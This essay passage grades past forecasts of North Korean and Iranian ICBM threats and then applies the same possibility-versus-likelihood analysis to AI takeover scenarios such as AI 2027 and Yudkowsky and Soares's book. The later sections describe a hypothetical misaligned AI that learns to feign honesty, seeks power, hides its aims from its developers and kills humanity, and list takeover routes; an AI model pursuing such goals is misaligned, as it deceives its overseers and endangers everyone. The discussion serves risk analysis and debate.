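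North Korea's ICBMs were different missiles from the Unha, though the Washington research institute CSIS says much of the progress came from technology developed for the Unha. North Korea tested the Hwasong-14 in July 2017 and the heavier Hwasong-15 that November, followed by the Hwasong-17 in 2022, the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024. According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Solid ICBM Probably Intended for MIRVs* (2024), the Hwasong-18 could already reach targets throughout the United States, so the Hwasong-19's extra power was probably for carrying heavier payloads, such as several warheads.

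38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) records that North Korea flew no ICBMs in 2025. But the country displayed another new ICBM, the Hwasong-20, that October. A year later it launched a "hypersonic" ballistic missile, which Panda (2026), in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, thought was probably its most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20.

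North Korea has fired its ICBMs almost straight up, so that they come down in the sea nearby, and has yet to test one on a normal trajectory. A South Korean military official quoted by The Korea Times (2024) said the Hwasong-19 probably needed more tests, such as one on a normal trajectory. A warhead on that path enters the atmosphere at a shallower angle and stays hot for longer, so the steep flights only partly test whether it would survive. The nuclear side of the programme is further along. North Korea exploded six nuclear devices between 2006 and September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*.

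Iran put its first satellite, weighing 27 kg, into orbit in February 2009 on a small two-stage rocket, and has launched several more since. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026), in *Donald Trump's Iranian missile claim unsupported by US intelligence, say sources*, report that experts think Iran could turn its space launch vehicles into ICBMs. Iraq never came close to building an ICBM. According to Thielmann, it was working on a missile with a range of 200 km when American troops invaded in 2003.

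### The scorecard

| Source | Statement | Kind | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 estimate | No further country will have a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states | Likelihood, worded as certainty | 2010 | Correct, as far as is publicly known |
| 1995 estimate | The Taepo Dong 2, able to reach parts of Alaska, could be operational between 2000 and 2005 | Possibility | None, since this was an earliest date | First flight failed in 2006 |
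| Commission, 1998 | North Korea could inflict major destruction on the United States about five years after deciding to | Possibility | Five years from an unknown date | First ICBM flight in 2017 |
| Commission, 1998 | Iran could do the same | Possibility | Five years from an unknown date | No ICBM flight |
| Commission, 1998 | Iraq could do so ten years after UN controls ended | Possibility | Ten years from the end of controls | Invasion removed the government first |
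| Commission, 1998 | North Korea and Iran were already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory | Intention | 1998 | Plausible for North Korea, doubtful for Iran |
| 1999 estimate | North Korea would probably test the Taepo Dong 2 that year, unless politics delayed it | Likelihood | End of 1999 | No test until 2006, after a freeze |
| 1999 estimate | The United States would "most likely" face a North Korean ICBM threat | Likelihood | 2015 | Correct if a space launch counts, otherwise late |
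| 1999 estimate | It would "probably" face an Iranian one | Likelihood | 2015 | Wrong |
| 1999 estimate | Iran could test an ICBM with a heavy payload between 2005 and 2010, with Russian help | Possibility | 2010 | No test, which does not refute it |
| 1999 estimate | Iran was likely to test a space launch vehicle that it could turn into an ICBM with a heavy payload | Likelihood | 2010 | It launched one, but too small for that payload |
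| 1999 estimate | Russia and China were unlikely to sell a complete ICBM | Likelihood | About 2015 | No known sale |

Only the likelihood judgments have clear results. A judgment that something could happen turns out true if it happens in time, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the judgment was wrong.

### The 1995 forecast at its deadline

The main judgment of 1995 held for the period it covered and for more than six years afterward. It would have held even if the drafters had included Alaska and Hawaii, since North Korea's two attempts to fly the Taepo Dong 2 before the end of 2010 both failed. The drafters did err about Alaska, by expecting the danger too soon.

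The 1995 estimate was right, but that does not settle whether it should have said "will". GAO's complaint was about how much confidence the evidence supported in 1995, which events through 2010 could not show. A forecaster who gives an event a 95 percent chance is right 19 times out of 20, and on those occasions looks as good as one who claimed to be certain. The Gates panel, which preferred "unlikely", was also right.

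The forecast supported Bush's plan to have interceptors in Alaska and California by January 2005, more than twelve years before North Korea first flew an ICBM. If a defence takes six years to build, a government that knew the future could have started in 2011 and still been ready. Nobody knew the future, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger does not materialise. But those who said in 1998 that the country had time to wait and keep developing the technology have a better case now than they did then.

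Supporters of the Commission can fairly reply that the question asked in 1995 covered only the years to 2010. North Korea did later build the missile, and a reader who took "not within 15 years" to mean "not a serious worry" would have been badly misled. Woolsey said in 1996 that the question was too narrow, and the missile tests of 2017 support his view.

### Thielmann's verdict and the missing start date

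In July 2003, on the fifth anniversary of the Commission's report, Thielmann said that the period covered by its warning had ended and called the report a false alarm. None of the emerging missile states had flown a missile as far as 3,000 km, and the Taepo Dong 2 had not flown. None of the Commission's other scenarios, such as a launch from a ship, had happened either.

He was counting from publication, whereas the Commission had counted from a decision. Nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided to build an ICBM, and the answer changes the score completely. Counting to the first Hwasong-14 flight in July 2017, the programme took:

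- at least 29 years if North Korea had decided by 1988, as Walpole believed
- 19 years if it decided when the Commission reported
- 5 years if it decided in 2012, soon after Kim Jong Un came to power

Almost any outcome will fit a five-year figure whose starting point is secret, so anyone who prefers the last date can say that the Commission was exactly right.

But the Commission also claimed that North Korea was already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory. If so, the five years had begun by 1998, and North Korea should have been able to inflict major destruction by 2003. Counting the five years from 2012 contradicts the Commission's claim about what North Korea was doing in 1998.

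Both claims could be true if North Korea never met Garwin's conditions, which included full funding. A bankrupt government might pursue a missile for years without meeting them, and this may well be what happened. But the five-year figure would then apply to a richer North Korea than the real one, which was the country that worried the Commission's readers.

The Commission's claim about Iran's intentions has held up less well. In 1998 the Commission wrote that Iran was pursuing missiles to threaten American territory. Twenty-seven years later, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025) still treated an Iranian ICBM as something that could follow "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability". Iran may have started and stopped in between, or kept its options open by building space rockets, but the agency did not think Iran had already decided to build an ICBM.

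### Later claims that the Commission was right

Supporters of missile defence praised the Commission in 2013, after the leak of an intelligence assessment that North Korea could make a nuclear warhead small enough for a missile. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* held that the report's findings had "stood the test of time remarkably well". Its author conceded that the threats had taken more than 15 years to mature. This is a large concession, because the report is best known for warning that a country could have long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to build them. The article also equates North Korea's satellite launcher with an ICBM, although a launcher doesn't need a re-entry vehicle.

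The article was right in its broadest argument, that every country the Commission had worried about except Iraq had become more dangerous. But the agencies had expected the same in 1999, so this is no reason to prefer the Commission's judgment to theirs.

The flights of 2017 were much stronger evidence for the Commission's view. North Korea, a poor and isolated country, had built an ICBM without the long series of tests that American engineers would have wanted. It flew the Hwasong-14 twice and the Hwasong-15 once before declaring its nuclear force complete. The Commission had predicted this approach, while the 1995 estimate had assumed about five years of flight tests.

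The same flights also undercut Thielmann, the Commission's best-known critic. In July 2016 he told an audience of retired intelligence officers and diplomats that the Commission and the 1999 drafters had been "spectacularly wrong". He pointed out that the only ICBMs North Korea had paraded had never flown, but within twelve months it had flown a new one. He also said that the Commission had "essentially predicted" that three countries would be able to build ICBMs within five years. He made the report sound more foolish by leaving out its condition that the five years would start only when a country decided to acquire the missiles. Spring had left out the same condition at the Heritage Foundation in 1998 to make the report sound more urgent.

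His criticism still holds for Iran and Iraq. Of the three countries that the Commission named, one has flown an ICBM in 28 years.

### How the 1999 drafters graded themselves

The 1999 estimate briefly reviews the agencies' earlier forecasts about North Korea. In 1994 they had warned that North Korea would start testing the Taepo Dong 2 within a few years and might deploy it in 2000 or later. The National Intelligence Council admitted that the predicted test dates were too early and that analysts had missed the third stage, errors Walpole also described to the Senate. But it said analysts had correctly projected when North Korea would have a missile with the potential to reach 5,500 km.

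Counting the forecast as a success is generous, because analysts had expected a two-stage Taepo Dong 2 and North Korea instead launched a Taepo Dong 1, whose third stage failed. The Taepo Dong 2 did not fly until about ten years after the earliest dates analysts had given.

The drafters wrote that they were more confident of noticing an ICBM programme than of describing the missile. Later events supported that judgement. The drafters had expected North Korea to turn the Taepo Dong 2 into a weapon, but the missiles that eventually threatened the United States were Hwasongs, which travel on trucks.

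The forecast of a first successful North Korean flight test by 2015 was right if a space launch counts, because North Korea launched a satellite in December 2012. If the test had to be of an actual missile carrying a reentry vehicle, the prediction was off by about a year and a half, which is still quite good for a 15-year forecast.

They did badly on Iran, though some of their analysts did better than others. Suppose that, for a test before 2015, the "very likely" of Walpole's group meant 85 percent, the second group's "better than even" 60 percent and the sceptics' "less than even" 40 percent. The absence of a test then had a 15 percent chance if the first group was right, 40 percent if the second was, and 60 percent if the third was. A reader who trusted the three equally in 1999 should, once the deadline passed, have put the chance that the sceptics had the best view at about 52 percent:

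0.60 ÷ (0.15 + 0.40 + 0.60) ≈ 0.52

Walpole's group would be left with about 13 percent. One country's missile programme is too little evidence to rank forecasters confidently, but this kind of check was not possible with the Commission's report.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, the one agency that dissented on Iran in the 2001 estimate, was also right. Thielmann, who worked there at the time, reports that the bureau told the Senate in February 2001 that only North Korea could threaten American territory with new missiles that decade, and only if North Korea ended its freeze on missile tests. North Korea did end the freeze, but by the end of the decade it had still not successfully flown a missile with the range to reach American territory.

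### Whether diplomacy or the warning changed the outcome

A forecast can fail because somebody acted on it. The 1999 estimate allowed for this with the words "unless delayed for political reasons", and North Korea's freeze came within weeks of its release. Senator Cochran asked Walpole in February 2000 what effect the freeze would have. According to the hearing record published by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Walpole said any constraint on a programme was a good thing but believed that work on the ground was continuing.

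The Taepo Dong 2's failure in 2006 suggests that the missile was still unfinished during the freeze. The freeze may have slowed its development, since engineers who saw a rocket fail in 1999 could have fixed it by 2002. North Korea took almost six and a half years to get from its first Taepo Dong 2 flight to a satellite in orbit. If it had begun flight tests in late 1999 and taken as long, it would have succeeded in about 2006. This is only a rough guess, because money and foreign help might have come faster or slower in those years. But it suggests that diplomacy delayed the rocket by several years and that North Korea would not have succeeded by 2003 even without diplomacy.

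North Korea began a second testing freeze in 2018, during its talks with President Trump, and resumed ICBM tests in 2022. It had paraded a new ICBM, the Hwasong-17, in 2020, so development had evidently continued during this freeze too.

In Iran's case, export controls, sanctions, the 2015 nuclear agreement and the country's own declared limit of 2,000 km on the range of its missiles overlapped, so no one can separate their effects. In 2016, according to Thielmann, the American military thought Iran could field an ICBM as soon as 2020, though the agreement made a nuclear warhead unlikely for another 10 to 15 years. Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran did not field an ICBM in 2020.

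A supporter who credits the Commission's warning for some of this should be able to name something it led to that slowed a missile programme. Its clearest effect was on missile defence, and interceptors in Alaska do not stop Iran from testing engines. They might persuade Iran's government that an ICBM is not worth the money, but Thielmann said in 2016 that there was no evidence of strategic defences discouraging anyone. North Korea, the main country the interceptors were meant for, built ICBMs anyway.

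### The 2025 chart and its condition

In January 2025 Trump ordered a new nationwide missile defence, later named Golden Dome. According to the Polish research institute PISM, no formal NIE on the threat preceded his announcement of the programme on 20 May. A week before the announcement, the Defense Intelligence Agency had published its one-page chart. The agency's press release, *DIA releases 'Golden Dome' missile threat assessment* (2025), said the chart was meant to depict threats that such a system "would defend against". The agency therefore had no reason to include a weapon carried by truck or brought into a harbour by ship. *The Bunker* (2025), a newsletter from the spending watchdog POGO, objected that the chart was an infographic and not an assessment.

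According to the chart, Iran has space launch vehicles that "it could use to develop a militarily-viable ICBM by 2035 should Tehran decide". This is a judgment about what is possible if Iran decides to build such a missile, much like the Commission's central finding.

The 1995 estimate counted a missile once it was deployed, while the 1999 estimate required only one successful test. "Militarily viable" sounds closer to the 1995 standard, so the date is later than it would be under the 1999 one. The date is also the last year the chart covers, so the forecast may mean that Iran would need ten years, or only that it could finish at some point within that period.

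The chart's own figures also omit the condition. The row for 2035 lists 60 ICBMs for Iran and 50 for North Korea, although Iran had none in 2025 and North Korea had ten or fewer. A dashed line marks Iran's missile path as potential, but the number 60 has no such mark. In January 2026, eight months after the chart was published, a reporter for The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles" by 2035, and then quoted the sentence with the condition in it. The reporter had presented a possibility as a plan, partly because of the chart's layout.

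### Before and during the war of 2026

On 24 February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran was "working to build missiles that will soon reach the United States of America" (Al-Monitor, 2026). He attached no condition and stated Iran's intentions as fact, though they were an open question. The next day his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said more cautiously that Iran was on a pathway to "one day" being able to build such weapons. Because "one day" sets no deadline, his claim could never be proved wrong.

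People who had seen the intelligence told Landay and colleagues that it did not support the president. Two of them said the 2025 assessment had not changed. Another said Iran would probably need "up to eight years at the earliest" for an operational ICBM, even with Chinese or North Korean help. That phrase could mean at most eight years or at least eight years, but eight years is not "soon" on either reading.

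On 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Trump again said that Iran could "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States. Sherman (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, pointed out that this contradicted the US government's own assessment.

The intelligence chiefs testified to the Senate on 18 March, in the third week of the war. The written threat assessment, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*, repeated the 2025 wording almost exactly. The Director of National Intelligence was vaguer when she spoke, saying that Iran had technology it could use "to begin to develop" a viable ICBM before 2035, if it tried (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Taken literally, this gives a date only for starting development. It was probably a slip, but it shows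 that a small change in wording can change what a forecast claims.

Tom Cotton, who chaired the committee, suggested that in six months Iran could have had an ICBM able to threaten the United States. Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, did not explicitly confirm this. Ratcliffe said that Iran would be able to reach the continental United States "if left unimpeded", but gave no date.

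The gap between the estimates of six months and nine years may come partly from the use of different milestones. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Landay and colleagues that Iran could already launch a very long-range missile because of its space programme. But he said it lacked a re-entry vehicle that could bring a nuclear warhead through the atmosphere, and that this needed a lot more work. Someone who counts any rocket that can fly far enough might defend a figure of six months, but without such a vehicle the warhead would burn up on the way down.

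None of these officials said how likely Iran was to decide to build an ICBM. Gabbard also repeatedly declined to tell the senators whether the agencies had judged Iran an imminent threat, saying that only the president could determine that. In 1996 McLaughlin had similarly left it to policymakers to weigh the consequences of error, but he accepted that the agencies had a duty to give them a judgment of the threat.

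Gabbard also named Pakistan, which had hardly figured in the earlier disputes. She said its missile development "potentially could include" ICBMs able to strike the United States. In the 1990s, analysts had studied Pakistan's missiles mainly as a danger to India, and the agencies had left the country off their list of possible ICBM threats. They had also left off Japan, as Cirincione complained in 2000.

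### Diego Garcia and the 2,000 km limit

Two days after the hearing, on 20 March, Iran fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint American and British base. *Iran Targeted Diego Garcia Base with Ballistic Missiles* (Holliday and Dowell, 2026) reports that one failed in flight and the other did not reach the island after an American warship fired an interceptor at it. The defence publisher Janes puts the base about 3,800 km from the nearest Iranian territory. Two weeks earlier, Iran's foreign minister had repeated that his country deliberately kept its missiles' range below 2,000 km. Iran denied responsibility for the launches, according to Asia Times.

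The attack was good evidence that Iran's missiles could fly farther than it had admitted, as Fortune (2026) noted. It was weaker evidence about the United States. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, a missile needs to reach about 5.4 km per second to fly 4,000 km, and about 7.2 km per second to fly 10,000 km. That does not sound like much more. But with a specific impulse of 2,500 newton-seconds per kilogram, the rocket equation gives:

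e^((7,200 − 5,400) ÷ 2,500) ≈ 2.1

A single-stage missile would need about twice the ratio of ignition weight to burnout weight, which in practice means adding a stage or building a much larger rocket. Iran's space launchers show that its engineers can build multistage rockets. Neither of the missiles fired at Diego Garcia is known to have carried a payload as heavy as a nuclear warhead, which would reduce the range.

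The claims about American cities continued after the main fighting. At an election rally in Mississippi in October, Trump warned that Iran could target Europe and the United States, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump warns Iran could Target Europe, US Cities* (2026). In mid-November, American officials estimated that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles of all kinds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) put the top of the range in its headline, although the officials had low confidence in the figures.

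On 7 November a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that the 2,000 km limit no longer applied. International Business Times' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Says It Lifted Its Limits on Ballistic Missile Range* (2026) notes that he named no new missile and gave no new range. He was describing what Iran now felt free to build. The bombing had damaged the factories Iran would need for an ICBM, but it may also have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want one.

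## Possibility and likelihood in disputes over AI takeover scenarios

In an AI takeover scenario, AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Typically, a company trains a system that is better than people at almost everything, the system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and nobody manages to stop it. This has never happened. Readers often can't tell whether people who write about it mean that it could happen or that it is likely.

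News coverage tends to blur the difference between what could happen and what is likely. In September 2026, The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* (2026) quoted a critic, Perry Metzger, who called such threats "implausible", which could mean that they cannot happen or only that they probably won't. On PBS News Hour, a contributor said that the people describing these scenarios assign probabilities to them and were not necessarily calling the worst case highly probable, "but it is on the table, it is possible". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that "doom" means human extinction to some people and something less complete to others.

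### What the AI 2027 scenario claims

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), written by a small team at the AI Futures Project under Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the systems can do the work of the best human programmers, and by December they are far better than any person at every cognitive task. China steals one of the models along the way. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals other than the ones they tried to give it, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

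The story has two endings. If the committee races on, the AI designs successors loyal to it, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, the company moves to a safer design and the American systems turn out to be on humanity's side.

The AI 2027 team called its scenario its "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures", and said it was aiming for predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a team member, explained how the two descriptions fit together in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). On the most important points, such as the speed of progress and whether the systems are misaligned, the team wrote down what it thought most likely. It then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI ends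 up with.

He also gave a good reason for not choosing the most likely event at every step. If there is a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will describe two years in which nothing extraordinary happens, although the chance of at least one such event in that time is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). A realistic story therefore has to include some unlikely events, and a critic can always call one of them far-fetched.

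AI 2027 is partly a forecast and partly an attempt to show that a takeover can be described from start to finish. Lifland said that many people had asserted that various things could happen without working out what they would look like. The team wrote the hopeful ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. The hopeful ending depends on luck, and the team tried for a while to write one that would still work if a few months' delay was not enough to fix the AI, but they had trouble making the politics believable.

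Lifland thought that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. It probably does, and the experiments on imagined events suggest that this can also make people overestimate how likely the scenario is.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 takes its title from the single year its team thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team now defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team was not confident that AGI would arrive that year. Its members' medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

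The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent.

By January 2026, both medians had moved later, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. Several newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) objected that some of these articles had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median.

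*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines again, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly once more and judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They also reported that, as far as they knew, China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026. They considered their worst error to be their prediction of how much public attention AI would get.

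Few forecasters grade their own predictions this openly, and they can do so because the predictions have dates. Nobody could grade the Commission's five-year figure this way. But the grades so far cover the early part of the scenario, which is mostly about how fast AI improves. A team can be right about that and still be wrong about whether the AI would want to take over.

The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The missile analysts' "could" dates of 2001 had a similar condition, though those were earliest dates and the AI date is a median. Quoting the AI date without its condition repeats the mistake people made with Iran's 60 missiles. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed the condition while their published materials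 implied otherwise, so their older and newer dates are not strictly comparable.

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The group presented it as the least bad plan it knew of, so it is a recommendation, whereas the foreword to *AI 2027* said that scenario was not one.

### A claim of near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, and that this is easy to predict even though much else about the future is not. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes their analogy of an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even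 though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

The analogy explains how someone could be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But people are sure that ice will melt because they have watched it happen many times and have a well-tested theory of heat. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, so confidence about what one would do has to come entirely from theory.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same form as the Commission's central finding. Both give a condition without saying when it will be met or how likely that is. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe what they think would happen, not only what could happen, once somebody builds superhuman AI.

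One of the book's three parts tells the story of an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this story "isn't a prediction" and warn against becoming fixated on one narrative. They are right, because if a story depends on ten choices and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰). The Sable story is an aid to thought and gives readers no reason to be certain, however gripping they find it. The book's near-certainty has to come from its other arguments, so finding a weak step in the story does not refute the book.

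In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that those other arguments were vague and theoretical, and used parables and analogies instead of evidence. The charge in their title is partly fair, because no observation can refute the book's main claim until somebody builds the machine, and by then it may be too late to matter. That is a good reason to distrust near-certainty, but not to think the danger is small.

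*Book Review*, a sympathetic response, judges the claim probably true, rewrites it as "everyone (probably) dies", and concludes that building such a machine under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise. It reaches much the same practical conclusion as the book from a weaker claim. If "probably" is enough to justify not building the machine, the stronger claim added little and gave critics an easier target.

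### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied possibility more directly. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its researchers looked for a describable scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the survival of the human species. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Killing everyone by any of these means would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but the researchers could not rule it out.

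They thought an AI would have to do four things to succeed: aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or failed to notice, and keep itself running after people were gone. Vermeer, the study's lead author, summarised the argument for a general audience in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, under a subheading to the effect that a little mathematics shows it "wouldn't be that easy".

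Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that the difficulty disappears once an AI is in control. The AI could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and it would have billions of years to finish because nobody could take back control. The AI 2027 team reasons similarly. Lifland called human deaths "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them.

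RAND and its critics were largely answering different questions, as the Commission and the intelligence agencies had been. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone, while the Observatory asked what an AI could do after people had lost. Neither answer gives the probability that an AI would gain control. RAND's subject, extinction, was also narrower than takeover. Most people would call it a catastrophe if an AI governed a living human population forever, or if it killed seven billion people and failed to find the rest, but neither would count as extinction.

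### Capability, motive and success

An estimate of a missile threat could be split into the chance of a decision and the chance of success. Takeover needs one more factor, because somebody first has to build a system that is capable of it:

chance of takeover by a date = chance that a capable AI exists in time × chance that it tries, given that it exists × chance that it succeeds, given that it tries

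The main texts disagree about different factors. The AI 2027 team expects the capability to arrive early. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when it will arrive, but they think motive and success would then follow almost automatically. RAND and the Observatory were arguing about success in its extreme form, killing everyone. A review of the book in Lawfare listed three questions that the book had not settled: how hard it is to align an AI with what people want, whether a misaligned AI would actually manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first question concerns motive, and the second concerns success. The answer to the third could change any of the factors, since governments might use the time to prepare or waste it.

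The least familiar factor is motive, and AI 2027 sets out one theory of it. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its systems mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, with a smaller amount of training in honesty. The training process can check only a narrow range of claims, so outside that range it rewards answers that only look honest as well as those that are. Acquiring knowledge and resources helps with almost any task, and at first the system pursues them to be a better assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the system comes to want influence for its own sake. It then realizes that its developers would stop it if they knew.

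Each step is reasonable, but the AI Futures Project says there is no consensus in the literature on what goals early AGI would have, and it presents its account as a guess made in order to be concrete. Someone could accept the first half, in which the AI learns to look honest, and still doubt that this would lead to a coherent plan against its makers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, mainly dispute the claims about capability and success. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adopted them slowly. They distinguished what a system can do from the power that people give it. They argued that an AI would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with something important, and that a dangerous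 one would usually fail there. In AI 2027, the misaligned system does excellent work and behaves well until it has the power it wants, so it would pass this test. Whether a real system would be that patient and consistent is again a question about motive.

Moderate disagreements over each factor can multiply into a much larger disagreement over the probability of takeover. Someone who gives each of the three factors a 63 percent chance gets 25 percent for takeover, while someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets 0.1 percent. The first result is 250 times the second, although the two people differ only about sixfold on each factor.

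Two people can also reach the same overall estimate for different reasons. Suppose one gives capability 90 percent, motive 10 percent and success 55 percent, and the other swaps the first two figures. Both arrive at about 5 percent. The first expects such machines soon but thinks they will probably be harmless. The second doubts anyone will build one in time, but would be alarmed if somebody did. They would react very differently to news of a technical breakthrough.

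### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Sceptics often list everything that has to go wrong and multiply the chances. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was worried about takeover, used this method too. In a 2021 report he estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six conditions, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. The product is about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

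Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, extended the method to include the uncertainty in each conditional probability. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6 percent. He thought a single average was misleading when opinions about each step differ by several orders of magnitude, because multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a few very high results that pull the average up. On his figures, the risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

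Yudkowsky has called reasoning of this kind the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example comes from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Silver's arithmetic was correct, but he had not properly conditioned the chance at each stage on Trump having survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived three stages that he was expected to fail is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the next three should go up. Similarly, an AI that had fooled its developers during testing would probably be good at fooling other people too.

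A writer can also make either takeover or safety look improbable by dividing it into enough parts. If avoiding a takeover requires five things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of avoiding it is only 33 percent.

People who are worried about takeover more often consider how many routes could lead to it. An AI might use persuasion, hacking or a biological weapon, or slowly accumulate responsibility, and it needs only one of these routes to work. If ten independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Commission reasoned similarly about ships, foreign bases and purchased missiles, and the ice-cube analogy is also similar.

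This argument helps with only one of the three factors. All ten routes depend on an AI that wants to take over. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the chance of a takeover by at least one route is 10 percent of 40 percent, or 4 percent, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 10 percent. The routes are also not independent, since a defence that catches an AI copying itself to outside computers would block several of them. Adding routes is a good answer to someone who says that one particular plan would fail, but not to someone who doubts that an AI would make the plan.

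### What forecasters say

The numbers that people quote come from several surveys with different questions.

| When | Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | AI experts in a forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Late 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | Sceptics in a follow-up study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% |
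| 2023 | Concerned participants in the same study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Late 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at any time | 5% |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Year in which AGI exists, if it does before 2100 | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | Year in which AGI exists, if it does before 2100 | 2047 |

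Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. The 2022 answers are older than nearly all the AI systems people now use, and the 2023 answers are not much newer, so both are weak evidence of what the same people would answer in December 2026.

The 2026 panel's forecasts are recent but do not cover takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so without that assumption the experts' chance of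 AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) than 50.

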